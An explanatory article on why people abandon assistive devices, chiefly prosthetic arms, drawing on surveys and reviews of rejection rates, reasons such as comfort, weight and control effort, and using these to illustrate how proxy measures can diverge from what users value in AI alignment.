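# What assistive technology abandonment reveals about aligning AI tools with what users value

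## What is assistive technology abandonment, and why does it bear on AI alignment?

Assistive technology is any device or software that a disabled person uses to do things or take part in life, from a white cane to a phone app that describes photographs. More than 2.5 billion people need at least one such product, including glasses and hearing aids, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Assistive technology* (2024). Many people who receive a device later stop using it, which researchers call abandonment. Sometimes the device broke or never fitted. In other cases it worked as designed, but its owner stopped using it anyway. Those cases bear on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people value, because they suggest that a machine can work as specified without giving its user what they wanted.

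Britt Young, a geographer and technology writer in California, was born without most of her left forearm. As a child she wore a simple motorised hand, which she later gave up for a lifelike arm with no powered parts. In 2018 she got a Bebionic, the flagship powered hand of the German company Ottobock, which has separately moving fingers and a set of programmed grips. The original bill was $72,000, of which she paid $13,000. She threw a party for the new arm and cut the cake with it. She wrote in Input's *I have one of the most advanced prosthetic arms in the world* that this was one of the last times she used it.

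The hand worked and could crush a can, but its three pounds felt heavy on a limb that normally carries nothing, and the socket made her sweat. To reach the grip she wanted, she had to cycle through all the others by repeatedly flexing her muscles twice in quick succession. With the hand on, she could hold a plate at a party and gesture with her other hand, but she could do that without a prosthesis too. "I become more disabled when I wear one," she concluded. She did not give up devices altogether. 99% Invisible's *The Lows of High Tech* reported that a couple of times a week she straps on a socket with swappable attachments, including a clamp for kettlebells and a "mushroom" for push-ups, neither of which looks like a hand.

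### What counts as abandonment

Abandonment means that a person stops using a device they received or bought. Several other situations look the same to an observer.

Many people without an assistive device, such as a prosthetic arm, never had one to abandon, so their lack of one doesn't show that they rejected it. WHO reports that in some low-income countries as few as 3% of people have the assistive products they need, compared with 90% in some high-income countries.

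Part-time use of an assistive device can look like failure even when the device meets its user's needs. *Long-Term Home-Use of Sensory-Motor-Integrated Bidirectional Bionic Prosthetic Arms* describes two women who took home experimental arms that gave them a sense of touch and kept them for two years. Near the end, they wore them for about five hours a week. Both felt they could do their jobs and get through the day without a prosthesis, but one said she needed hers for laundry, cutting vegetables and opening things. Five hours a week may be all the use she had for it, though she also found the arm too heavy and uncomfortable to wear for long.

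People also stop using a device because something better has replaced it. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018), in *Assistive Technology Abandonment*, give the example of the talking colour detectors that blind people used to check their clothes, which phone apps have since replaced. They call this positive abandonment, as they do when a person no longer needs the device, and they set both cases aside. Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026), in *From abandonment to adoption*, instead define abandonment as non-use of a device or its replacement with a different type of device, which includes switching from a colour detector to a phone.

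Recovery is hard to isolate as a reason people stop using assistive devices. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* reports device histories from ten stroke survivors. Nine had used a standing frame or support in hospital, and none went on using one after discharge. The recorded reasons included improvement, but also the price and bulk of the equipment, and one participant still needed the device but could not get it. The records don't separate these reasons, so nobody can tell how many of the nine stopped simply because they had recovered.

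One survey shows how much the definition of abandonment matters. For *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation*, Resnik, Ekerholm and colleagues (2019) interviewed 776 American veterans by telephone, all of whom had lost one hand or arm. Sixty per cent used a prosthesis, 33% had used one in the past but no longer did, and 6.8% had never used one. Yet 49.9% said they had stopped using a prosthesis at some point, so more than a hundred of them must have been using one again, or still using a different one, when they were interviewed. The abandonment rate is therefore 33% if it covers only people who no longer use a prosthesis, or 50% if it covers everyone who ever gave one up. Mistakenly adding the people who never started to the 33% would make it about 40%. Among current users, 19% wore the prosthesis for less than two hours a day, and a researcher could plausibly count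 them as either users or abandoners. Choices like these explain some of the wide spread in published abandonment rates.

Whether someone counts as having abandoned a device also depends on when they are asked. One man interviewed for *Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* lost his right arm in an accident at sea in 1997, wore a prosthesis for five years, gave it up because it was cumbersome, and lived without one for nearly twelve years. In 2014 surgeons fixed an implant to the bone so that a prosthetic arm could attach there instead of through a socket, and he began using one again. A survey would have counted him as having abandoned prostheses in 2010 but as a user in 2015.

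*Minor Resistance* reports that accessibility researchers mostly explain abandonment with two frameworks. The Technology Acceptance Model predicts adoption from how useful and easy to use people believe a device to be. The Matching Person and Technology model, developed by the psychologist Marcia Scherer, treats abandonment as a mismatch between the person, the device and the setting. A designer who followed the acceptance model would try to make Young's hand lighter and its grips quicker to reach, while one who followed the matching model might discover that Young wanted the kettlebell clamp instead.

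### The devices

Researchers have studied the abandonment of many kinds of device, from hearing aids and magnifiers to artificial arms. A passive arm, one of the three main types of artificial arm, has no motor or cable. It is usually silicone or plastic, often in the wearer's skin colour, and on some models the wearer can bend the fingers into position with the other hand. Fricano, Viva and colleagues (2026), in *Upper limb prostheses*, report that about one amputee in three uses a passive device, although researchers give these devices little attention.

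A body-powered arm works by a cable and a harness. When the wearer moves a shoulder, the cable tightens and opens or closes a hook or hand, which PBS compared to bicycle brakes. The cable also carries force back to the body, so the wearer can feel roughly how hard the hook is gripping.

In a myoelectric arm, such as Young's, electrodes inside the socket pick up electrical signals from the remaining muscles, and a processor turns them into commands for motors. There are usually two electrodes, so that tensing one group of muscles closes the hand and tensing the opposing group opens it. Two signals are too few to select each of many grips directly, so Young had to cycle through them, which Young found infuriating. Myoelectric arms need no cable to work the hand and can look more natural than a hook, but they are heavier, cost more and need repairs more often. Many also don't tolerate water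 and dirt well. PBS retells the story of a farmer, interviewed for a study of amputees in farming, who kept his $100,000 myoelectric arm in the closet for that reason.

A newer or more expensive arm is therefore not always better for a given job. Wolf Schweitzer, a forensic pathologist who lost an arm below the elbow, compared his myoelectric iLimb with a body-powered arm he had helped develop (Schweitzer, Thali and Egger, 2018, *Case-study of a user-driven prosthetic arm design*). Sweat cut off his control of the iLimb after ten minutes, and his shortest examinations took thirty minutes. The body-powered arm kept working. His experience shows how much the better choice depends on the work, but he is one man in an unusually hard job, judging a device partly of his own making, so his case cannot establish which technology is better in general.

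A wheelchair-mounted robot arm is a motorised arm on the side of a power wheelchair, for people who have little use of their own arms. It can lift a cup or pull open a door. The user typically steers it with a joystick or switches. The arm has more joints than the joystick has directions, so the user has to change modes in the middle of a task. Some versions use shared autonomy, in which software combines its own command with the user's to move the arm.

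Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) refers to the devices and methods that people use to communicate when they cannot rely on speech. These range from a board of letters or pictures to a tablet that speaks what the user selects by touch, switch or gaze. Selecting words this way is slow, so many devices predict the next word or phrase.

AI image describers are the newest of these tools. A blind person points a phone or camera glasses at something, a model describes it, and the person can ask follow-up questions. Barak Ventura and colleagues name Be My Eyes and Seeing AI as popular examples, and note that research on how many people stop using such apps is particularly scarce.

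### Alignment and proxy measures

In research on advanced AI, alignment covers concerns as large as systems that act against human interests altogether. For assistive devices, the relevant question is narrower: whether a tool serves what its user values or only a proxy measure. A proxy measure is something easy to measure, such as speed or task success, that designers use in place of what the user cares about. Designers can hardly do without proxies, since a laboratory can't directly measure how good someone's life is. The harm comes when they improve the proxy without improving the user's life.

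In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, a review of 90 papers on the social side of accessibility, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) trace how early research judged assistive devices mainly by task completion, errors and the time people took to become independent. Results from prosthetics suggest that tests of function can miss benefits that matter to users. In the review by Fricano and colleagues, prosthetic hands with separately moving fingers show no statistically significant gain over simpler myoelectric hands on two standard tests of hand function, yet their users report better satisfaction and quality of life after six months or more. Several surveys also find that people with cosmetic arms, which cannot actively grip anything, report a quality of life at least as high as that of myoelectric users. The surveys cannot show that the cosmetic arm is the cause, since people who are content with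 one may differ in other ways.

Continued use is also a proxy. Petrie and colleagues observe that often the only check on whether a clinician chose the right device is whether the user abandoned it. They add that people frequently need assistive technology without wanting it, because the alternative is not doing the task at all. Such a person may use a device every day and still dislike it. For AI tools, Barak Ventura and colleagues propose measuring how many people are still using a product after 30, 90 and 365 days, alongside satisfaction and quality of life. The additional measures matter because an evaluator who looked only at retention would count reluctant users as successes.

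Choosing a measure involves choosing which preferences should count. A stated preference is what a person reports wanting. An inferred preference is what an observer concludes she wants from her behaviour, for instance from a log of the hours a device was worn. A value she endorses on reflection is one she would stand by after trying the alternatives and thinking about why she wanted the thing.

These differed in Young's case. In 2018 she wanted the Bebionic, sought out a new prosthetist and got it. Within weeks, a log of her wearing time would have suggested the opposite, but it would not have shown why. She decided only later that her excitement had mostly been about the chance to be "something other than disabled", a cyborg. Even then her view was not quite settled, since she wrote the essay while shopping for another arm and ended it thinking she might not buy one. Developers of AI assistants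 can choose from the same kinds of evidence. They can ask people to rate answers or watch what people keep using, and both are much easier than finding out what people would endorse after thinking it over.

### What a device is for

Under the medical model of disability, the problem lies in a person's body, and a device exists to restore missing function. A 1988 American law defined assistive technology in similar terms, as tools to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities". Under the social model, much of the problem lies in surroundings that other people built, such as stairs and high counters, and in how they behave, such as by staring. A working prosthetic hand that nobody wears is lost function under the medical model, to be remedied with a better hand or more training, but it may not be lost function under the social model. Young told 99% Invisible that designers could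 have made kitchen counters and cars more adaptable from the start, instead of trying to make every person "whole".

The social model also has limits, because some effects of losing an arm are physical. During his years without a prosthesis, the former seaman feared that his body was growing crooked from overusing one side, and he developed back pain and spasms. In the veterans' survey by Resnik and colleagues, 71% of those who had lost one arm reported pain in the other. Changing a person's surroundings, such as by redesigning a kitchen, would not remove this pain, though neither observation proves that wearing a prosthesis would have helped.

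Jang and colleagues would replace the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" They distinguish independence, which is doing things alone, from autonomy, which is acting on one's own values. A person who chooses to have an assistant cut up her dinner keeps her autonomy. She may be independent but lack autonomy if others leave her to struggle with a device she never chose.

People may refuse help that works for several reasons. In an article that KQED quoted, Young asks who prostheses are really for, which hints that the help may work by somebody else's measure rather than the user's. A person may also refuse because the effort outweighs the gain, because she wants to do the thing herself, or because nobody taught her to use the device. *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* reports that some people stop using their devices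 while staying actively involved in rehabilitation, and tentatively suggests that more empowered users may feel freer to decide for themselves. An unused device is consistent with all of these explanations, and a designer would need to fix something different for each.

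## How many people give up their devices, and what reasons do they give?

Estimates of how many people give up an artificial arm range from about one in five to more than four in five, largely because researchers asked different groups and counted different things. The reasons vary less. People most often say the arm is uncomfortable or heavy, or that it helps too little to be worth putting on.

### The main surveys

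The much-cited *Predictors of assistive technology abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen, obtained and used assistive devices of all kinds. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. Because one person may own several devices, the share of people who had given up on assistive technology altogether could differ. Abandonment was most common in the first year and after five years of use.

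Users were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it had been easy to get, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. Petrie and colleagues note that changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment. The link with devices that were easy to get is surprising. People who get a device with little effort may have had less chance to find out whether they want it, but the data can't test this explanation. The survey also relied on memory, and someone who dislikes her wheelchair may be more likely to remember that nobody asked her about it.

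The usual reference for rejection rates of artificial arms is a 2007 review by Biddiss and Chau, which averaged rates published over 25 years. Fricano and colleagues report that, in this review, adults rejected an average of 26% of body-powered arms and 23% of electric ones, which are mostly myoelectric, while children rejected 45% and 35%. Salminger and colleagues (2020) note in *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees* that about one person in five rejected prostheses altogether. This is lower than either adult average, probably because some people who reject one type of arm go on to use another.

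Salminger and colleagues suspected that such averages were too low, because most earlier surveys had recruited people through the clinics and workshops that fit prostheses. They instead used the records of the Austrian Trauma Insurance Agency, which runs seven hospitals, and wrote to all 68 adults they could identify who had lost an arm at or above the wrist in an accident. Twenty-five replied, and 11 of those did not use a prosthesis, which gives the paper's rejection rate of 44%. One of the 11 had never received a prosthesis because they had no working muscle to control it. Excluding that person, 42% (10 of 24) had stopped using one. Of the five non-users who said how long they had tried, four had given up in less than a month.

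The Austrian team also tested whether newer technology had increased prosthesis use. Lighter batteries, custom silicone sockets and hands with separately moving fingers had all reached clinics in the preceding years. The share of respondents who used a prosthesis was almost the same among those who lost their arm before 2006 (7 of 13) and those who lost it later (6 of 11). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.939).

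But the test covered only 24 people, so it could have missed a large change. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 40 percentage points worse to 40 points better. The date of an amputation is also a poor measure of the technology's age, since someone who lost an arm in 1998 may be wearing a hand from 2017.

Rejection rates among American veterans offer some evidence of improvement. In *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm*, Resnik, Borgia and Acluche (2017) cite an earlier national survey in which 30% of Vietnam veterans had rejected their prostheses, compared with 22% of veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. The younger group had more advanced arms. Resnik and colleagues point out that this group had also received nearly twice as many arms, and that many had been fitted and trained promptly at specialised amputation centres. The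 younger veterans had also had fewer years in which to give up their prostheses. Any of these differences could explain the lower rate.

It is hard to say which type of prosthetic arm people abandon more. In the later veterans' survey of 776 people who had lost one arm, 276 had at some time given up a body-powered arm and 135 a myoelectric one. But body-powered arms were the main arm of 326 current users, compared with 96 for myoelectric arms, so relative to the number of people relying on each type, more had given up a myoelectric arm. This comparison is crude, because a person can give up one body-powered arm and wear another. Resnik and colleagues also cite earlier rates that put the types in the opposite order, at 39% for myoelectric hands, 50% for body-powered hooks and 53% for passive hands.

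In the veterans' survey, 91% of the 32 people who had lost both arms used at least one prosthesis, compared with 60% of those who had lost one. A person with one natural hand can already do a great deal with it, so they have much less to gain from a prosthesis than a person with none.

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of denominator can change the figure considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people have lost an arm, 80 of them receive a prosthesis, and 48 still wear it. The abandonment rate is 40%, because 32 of the 80 have stopped. But a survey of everyone with limb loss could report 52% non-use, because 52 of the 100 don't wear a prosthesis. If a clinic still sees 60 of the 80, and 45 of those wear their prosthesis, it will report that 25% have stopped. All three figures are correct, but the clinic's is the lowest because only 3 of the 20 people it no longer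 sees still wear their prosthesis.

Studies that recruit through clinics probably undercount people who don't use a prosthesis, because those people have no reason to stay in touch. Schweitzer and colleagues report an estimate that true rates of non-use are higher than the published ones for this reason. The Austrian team avoided this problem by recruiting from insurance records, but 43 of the 68 people they contacted never replied. Those 43 resembled the 25 who did reply in age, sex and level of amputation, but nobody knows whether they wear a prosthetic arm. The rejection rate would be 16% if all of them did and 79% if none did.

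Rejection rates also vary with the level of amputation. In earlier research that Resnik and colleagues cite, 6% of people who had lost an arm below the elbow rejected their prosthesis, compared with 57% above the elbow and 60% at the shoulder. Someone who has lost the elbow needs a longer, heavier prosthesis with more joints, and has fewer muscles left to control it. Eighteen of the 25 Austrian respondents had lost their arm above the elbow or at the shoulder, which may account for part of their high rejection rate.

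Other studies suggest the opposite. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a 59% rejection rate among people with amputations close to the wrist. People who keep most of their forearm can use it to hold and steady things, so they may find a prosthetic arm easier to use but also easier to do without. Which effect is stronger may depend on the people in the sample.

The rejection rate for prosthetic arms depends partly on whether the arm ends in a hand or a hook. Some studies found rejection rates of 80% to 87% for body-powered arms that end in a hand, according to *The Technological and Psychological Aspects of Upper Limb Prostheses Abandonment* (2025), a review from the University of Cagliari. Many wearers prefer a hook, which is lighter and lets them see what they are picking up.

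Researchers measure use in different ways, which adds to the spread in results. *Prosthesis usability experience is associated with extent of upper limb prosthesis adoption* describes how these differences make results hard to combine. The differences also help explain why summaries of the same literature disagree. *Prosthesis Usage and Functional Status in Upper Limb Amputees* gives a range of 27% to 56% for the share of people who use an arm prosthesis, while Salminger and colleagues give 9% to 81%.

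For most purposes, the useful figure is the share of people who received a device and have since stopped using all devices of that kind. The people surveyed should come from a list that doesn't depend on clinic visits. The Austrian survey comes closest to that design, but it is very small. The veterans' survey is much larger, and excluding people who had never used a prosthetic arm raises its figure from 33% to about 36%. The evidence suggests that between a quarter and a half of adults who have lost one arm stop using prosthetic arms.

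### The reasons people give

Two recent reviews summarize what users say about artificial arms. The Cagliari reviewers group the reasons for abandonment into comfort, function and reliability, and conclude that these have changed little since the 1990s. They acknowledge that their search was unsystematic. Caldas, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Prosthetic Needs*, searched more systematically and drew on 31 studies with 4,885 participants, but they collected what users need from an arm, which is not quite the same as why people stopped wearing one. The table compares the counts from this second review with the complaints in the Austrian survey.

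| Complaint or need | Respondents who complained of it, of 23 (Salminger and colleagues) | Participants in studies that mention it, of 4,885 (Caldas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 14 | 1,902 |
| Weight | 12 | 1,805 |
| Function | 10 | 4,233 (daily activities, work and leisure) |
| Durability and repairs | no figure | 2,287 |
| Price | no figure | 1,459 |
| Appearance | 6 | 1,600 (personalised design) |

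The right-hand column counts everyone who took part in a study that mentions the need, including participants who never raised it, so a few large studies can raise a row's total. The figure for function is high partly because that row covers almost everything a person might do with an arm. Across the reviews and surveys, comfort and weight come first, followed by too little gain in function, then reliability, cost and appearance. The top three are close, and their order changes from study to study. The veterans, for instance, most often named lack of function, "too much fuss", poor fit and heaviness.

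Comfort mostly depends on the socket, the cup that holds the prosthetic arm to the body. It can chafe, trap sweat and irritate the skin, and in a body-powered arm the harness can also dig in. Of the 10 Austrians who explained why they gave up their prosthetic arm, 7 named discomfort, 7 weight and 5 function. Many people who kept wearing theirs had the same complaints, so discomfort alone doesn't determine whether someone gives up the arm.

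Resnik, Borgia and Acluche asked 16 people who already had a prosthesis to compare it with the DEKA Arm, an advanced powered arm developed with US military funding, after using the new arm at home for up to 12 weeks. Fourteen preferred the DEKA Arm's overall function, but 14 preferred the weight of their own prosthesis. Of the 18 people who finished the home trial, 16 had wanted a DEKA Arm after training in the laboratory, but only 12 still did after using it at home. More than half of those who enrolled in the study didn't finish it, so these are the views of the more willing participants.

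When people complain about function, they are usually comparing the prosthesis with what they can do without one. Which hand they lost also seems to matter. In the Austrian survey, 10 of the 18 people who had lost their dominant hand did not use a prosthesis, compared with 1 of the 7 who had lost the other hand. Salminger and colleagues suggest that a prosthesis can more easily replace a hand that steadies objects than one that does fine work. The numbers are small, and the difference is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

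The types of arm differ most clearly in reliability. Half of the veterans who had given up a myoelectric arm said it was broken or unreliable, compared with 30% of those who had given up a body-powered one. A myoelectric arm's battery can run out during the day, and sweat or a shifting socket can disrupt the muscle signals that control it. The cables and straps of body-powered arms also wear out.

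How much cost matters depends on the country. Austria's public health system pays for prostheses in full, so cost is unlikely to be a reason there. In the United States, up to 48% of people who don't wear a prosthetic arm said cost influenced them, according to Salminger and colleagues. The Cagliari review cites a study of 727 people in which up to a quarter of those who had never used a prosthesis, or had abandoned one, said they couldn't afford the device or its repair. Some of these people had wanted a prosthesis but couldn't keep one working, which is a different problem from disliking it.

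Appearance ranks lower in most lists of reasons, though it matters a great deal to some people, and many wear a prosthetic arm mainly to avoid being stared at. According to the Cagliari review, users used to complain more about how the arm looked and how hard it was to operate, but more recently they have been disappointed because they expected so much of the technology.

Difficulty of control, unwanted automation and identity are therefore only some of the reasons people give up their devices. Users of myoelectric arms do complain about control, and identity overlaps with appearance, but the reviews don't list automation as a main reason for abandoning an arm. A designer could solve all three problems and still produce an arm that people stop wearing because it is hot, heavy or often in for repair.

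The reasons users give can also leave out causes they can't see, such as the quality of their care. *Beyond the Device* (Toda, 2026), an editorial by a Japanese orthopaedic surgeon, argues that rehabilitation affects whether people accept a prosthetic arm more than the device does. Toda cites the Austrian survey as evidence that training people and involving them in the decision would help most. The survey supports this only weakly, because the amount of training people had received made no significant difference to whether they used an arm.

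People who found their training useful were more likely to use their prosthesis, but people who like their prosthesis are also more likely to remember the training as useful. The Austrian team recommended involving patients in the choice of prosthetic arm, but reported no measure of how involved its respondents had been. Phillips and Zhao provide better support for that part of Toda's case, since they found more abandonment where nobody had considered the user's opinion.

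### Are myoelectric arms better than body-powered ones?

If people stop wearing prosthetic arms because they get too little from them, a more capable arm ought to help, but it costs more. In a 2013 analysis of 28 people in British Columbia, the first year with a myoelectric arm cost more than $35,000 on average, compared with about $15,000 for a body-powered one. The figures come from *Myoelectric and Microprocessor-Enabled Prostheses*, a review that Canada's Drug Agency published in October 2025 to help health services decide what to pay for.

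The reviewers searched for studies since 2015 that compared the two types of arm and found three, all American. Users of myoelectric arms did no better overall on measures of everyday function, quality of life or satisfaction. Results differed between types on some dexterity tests, such as moving small objects or putting pegs in holes, but the analysis did not establish which type was best. Caldas and colleagues describe a study in which people with body-powered arms handled small objects better than people with myoelectric ones.

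The reviewers concluded that myoelectric arms bring no added clinical benefit, but warned that the studies were small and could easily have missed a real difference. They also noted that most participants were white male veterans over 50, that two of the studies recruited from the same group over the same period, so some people may appear in both, and that no study assigned the arms at random. A farmer, for example, may have chosen a body-powered arm because he works outdoors, so his scores would reflect his work as well as his arm.

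None of the three studies compared how often people abandoned each type of arm. People who had given up their arm could not rate their satisfaction with it, so a type could score well even if its unhappiest users had abandoned it. Recent research has not shown that myoelectric arms are better on average. That doesn't mean the two types are equally good, and particular people may do much better with one of them.

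The same reviewers found a better case for computer-controlled knees. When researchers pooled studies of people with limited walking ability, those with computer-controlled knees fell less often than those with mechanical ones, though some of the researchers who pooled the studies worked for manufacturers. The value of added electronics seems to depend on what the device has to do.

### Women and men

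Women appear to reject artificial arms more often than men do. In a review of 15 studies, summarised in The O&P EDGE's *Women Tend to Reject Upper-limb Prostheses More Than Men Do* (2024), researchers concluded that this was true both of women offered a prosthesis and of women who already had one. They suggest that manufacturers don't design the weight and look of arms with women in mind, and that clinicians may not consider what women want to do with them.

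Only 5 of the 15 studies compared the sexes. Larger surveys don't resolve this because so few women take part. The veterans' survey included 21 women among its 808 respondents, and the DEKA trial had 2 among 32. With so few women, researchers can't tell whether women give up prosthetic arms because the arms are too heavy for them, because they have different goals, or because of something else, such as the kind of care they receive. The ranking of reasons above also mostly reflects men's reasons.

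### Hearing aids, mobility aids and AAC

The figures for other devices are patchier. Petrie and colleagues cite abandonment rates of up to 78% for hearing aids, but that figure is based on publications from 1996 and 1999, so it is a poor guide to hearing aids today.

In Phillips and Zhao's survey, people gave up mobility aids, such as walkers and wheelchairs, more often than other kinds of device. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker found something similar in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*. The 53 students in their study abandoned more mobility aids than any other kind of device, though they also used more of them than almost any other kind. The students had abandoned 51 devices in total, but the share of devices abandoned can't be calculated from these figures because most students could have owned several.

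Mobility aids may top these lists partly because people's mobility changes. A man with a progressive illness may move from a cane to a walker and then to a wheelchair, and a survey could count the cane and walker as abandoned even though both had served him well.

Results can vary widely even within one kind of device, such as the equipment people take home from hospital. Hoffmann and McKenna, in *A survey of assistive equipment use by older people following hospital discharge*, sent questionnaires to 127 former patients about ten weeks after they went home. The patients were using 363 of their 407 items, or 89%, including every bathboard, hand-held shower hose and stair rail. Gitlin and colleagues, in *Factors Predicting Assistive Device Use in the Home by Older People*, followed 86 patients for three months after a stroke, an amputation or an orthopaedic problem. The patients had gone home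 with 642 devices and used only half of them frequently or always.

The second group may have been nearly as willing to use equipment as the first. Using something "frequently" is a stricter test than using it at all. People in the second group had also gone home with more than seven devices each, compared with about three in the first, so some devices may have been spares or done much the same job as others.

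AAC devices are harder still to compare. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker sorted their students' devices by places and needs such as home, school, hearing and mobility, with no separate category for communication. A count of abandoned AAC devices would also need careful interpretation, because someone who puts away a speaking tablet still needs some way to communicate and may go back to a letter board.

### When giving up a device makes sense

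Phillips and Zhao linked abandonment to four factors, one of which was changed needs. Their 29.3% therefore probably includes some positive abandonment, such as when someone puts away a walking frame after her broken hip heals. How much is unclear, because people also abandon devices when their needs increase and the device no longer does enough.

Children born without a hand have not recovered from anything, and their needs may not have changed, yet they reject prostheses more often than adults do, at rates of 35% to 45%. For *Opinions of Youngsters with Congenital Below-Elbow Deficiency, and Those of Their Parents* (2013), Vasluian, de Jong and colleagues ran week-long online discussion groups with 42 Dutch children and teenagers aged 8 to 20, all born without part of one forearm. They ran separate groups for parents and for professionals such as therapists and prosthetists. Thirteen of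 the young people wore a prosthesis, and 22 of the other 29 had tried one.

Those who went without a prosthesis complained most often about its weight. Most said they could do everything they wanted without one, and many felt faster or more skilful that way. They had worked out their own methods, holding things with the short arm, the knees or the mouth, or taping a tool or a magnet to the arm. Some used simple attachments for cycling or playing an instrument.

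Even those who wore a prosthesis often took it off to eat, play or use a computer. One 15-year-old said it was easier to tie her shoelaces without hers because she had a better grip on the lace. Unlike people who lose a hand as adults, these children had never had to relearn how to do things.

Some of them had never chosen to have a prosthesis. The participants who had worn one got their first between the ages of six months and nine years, and several said their parents had made the decision when they were too young to. One family had their daughter wear her arm in the mornings and go without it in the afternoons so that she could find out which suited her. At 13, she no longer wore one. For a child like her, giving up the arm may be her first chance to decide, and counting it as abandonment treats a considered choice as a failed treatment.

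These volunteers described their own abilities, and the groups were too small and selective to show how common such views are. But Vasluian and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no difference in function between children who wear a prosthesis and children who don't. One professional in their study thought a clinic should at least make sure a child is not clumsier with a prosthetic arm than without it.

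Other children find a prosthesis useful. Caldas and colleagues describe one study in which children born without a hand found their prostheses practical for many activities, and another in which many people born with limb differences had adapted without one. In the Dutch groups, several teenagers relied on theirs for lifting heavy things, playing volleyball or hockey, or delivering newspapers. A 16-year-old girl wore hers to play football because she felt it helped her balance and she could manage better if she fell.

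## When does a device take too much effort to control?

Control burden is the attention, effort and practice a person needs to make a device do what they want. It becomes too much when the person has an easier way to do the same thing, such as using their other hand. People who wear artificial arms complain about control less often than about comfort and weight, but control is the complaint that automation can address most directly.

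### From muscle signal to movement

In a two-electrode myoelectric arm, the muscles that open and close the hand can also turn a powered wrist, but the wearer first has to switch the arm from hand to wrist. *Myoelectric Control Performance of Two Degree of Freedom Hand-Wrist Prosthesis* describes a common switching signal called co-contraction, in which the wearer tenses both muscles at once. Both signals have to stay above a threshold for a set time, between 30 and 100 milliseconds in that experiment. The muscles then turn the wrist until the wearer co-contracts again. Many prosthetic hands use a similar signal to change grip.

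Pattern recognition replaces the switching with a trained classifier, a program that uses muscle signals to identify which movement the wearer is attempting with the missing hand. It requires more electrodes, often eight pairs, around the forearm. The wearer first calibrates the classifier by attempting each movement in turn while the software records the signals as examples.

*Approaches for retraining sEMG classifiers for upper-limb prostheses* (Donnelly, Seminati and Metcalfe, 2025) describes software that cuts the signal into overlapping windows of 200 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds. For each window it calculates a few numbers, such as the average size of the signal and how often it crosses zero. The classifier compares these with the training examples and picks the most likely movement.

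### Turning over a cup

Suppose a woman with a prosthesis picks up a washed cup, turns it upside down and sets it on a drying rack. Her shoulder and elbow lift it, so the prosthesis only has to open, close and turn. The table lists the commands she gives if the hand starts closed with the right grip already selected. On her two-electrode prosthesis, the muscle that opens the hand also turns the wrist in the direction she needs.

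| Part of the task | Two electrodes with switching | Pattern recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Open the hand | Tense the opening muscle | Try to open the missing hand |
| Grasp the cup | Tense the closing muscle | Try to close it |
| Switch to the wrist | Tense both muscles together | No command |
| Turn the cup over | Tense the opening muscle | Try to turn the wrist |
| Switch back to the hand | Tense both muscles together | No command |
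| Let go | Tense the opening muscle | Try to open the hand |
| Total | 6 commands | 4 commands |

With two electrodes, she is most likely to drop the cup just after she first tries to switch. If she tenses one muscle too weakly, the arm doesn't switch, and when she then tenses the opening muscle to turn the cup, the hand opens instead. With pattern recognition she doesn't need to switch, but she drops the cup if the classifier mistakes "turn" for "open".

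Using fewer commands helps only if the arm recognizes each one about as reliably. Suppose, for illustration, that every command works 95% of the time, independently of the others. She would complete all six commands on 74% of attempts and all four on 81%. But if pattern recognition identified each of its four commands correctly less than about 93% of the time, it would fail more often than the six-command scheme.

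Classifiers can do much better than that in a single laboratory session, with Donnelly and colleagues citing accuracies above 99%. But they also report that accuracy typically falls by 23% between a morning and an afternoon session, and cite one average fall of 27% in ten people with intact arms. The electrodes shift, the arm changes position, the skin warms up and the muscles tire, so the signals no longer match the training examples.

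Software can correct isolated errors by taking a majority vote among neighbouring windows, but this doesn't correct a long run of errors from an electrode that has moved. The software can also ignore signals it can't classify confidently. This prevents some unwanted movements, but if it ignores too many, the hand stops responding.

### What wearers say about the effort

*Users’ and therapists’ perceptions of myoelectric multi-function upper limb prostheses* (Franzke, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 15 people who wore prosthetic hands with several functions and with seven therapists. Seven of the wearers were satisfied with two-electrode control overall, but 14 had complaints about it. Nearly everyone described switching between functions as a major problem, calling it slow, unreliable and mentally exhausting. One wearer said of a difficult muscle contraction, "then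 I do it twice, but I won't do it a third time."

Most of the 15 wearers interviewed used only two or three of their prosthetic hand's functions because they found the other switching signals confusing and hard to remember. Many preferred to lean or move a shoulder until the hand was at the right angle, or they used their other hand. They mostly used the prosthesis to hold things steady. All 15 still wore one, for between 3 and 17 hours a day, so the interviews show what effort wearers put up with or avoid, but not how many other people stopped wearing a prosthesis because of it.

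Wearers also have to watch the hand, because most myoelectric hands don't let them feel how hard they are gripping. Jabban, Metcalfe and colleagues surveyed 37 adults for *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback* (2022). Of those who had tried a prosthesis, 74% relied on looking at it, listening to its motors or feeling vibrations through the socket. The error they reported most often, named by 37.5%, was failing to hold an object without dropping or crushing it. Because 37.5% of 37 isn't a whole number, that figure probably covers only some of the respondents. People worried about holding babies and shaking hands.

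Distrust can last long after an error. One man whom Jabban and colleagues interviewed said he didn't wear his prosthesis all the time, partly because it might be only "90 or 95% reliable", which left him second-guessing it. If he used the hand 40 times a day at 95% reliability, it would fail twice a day, and he wouldn't know in advance when.

The people in these interviews often said they valued reliability over more functions. An extra grip helps only with the tasks that need it, but wearers have to watch an unreliable hand during every task. In a comparison Caldas and colleagues describe, two hands with many grips were no easier to use and no more useful than one with fewer, which fits this preference. But they also describe people who were willing to learn more complicated controls if these let them do more, so not all wearers want the simplest device.

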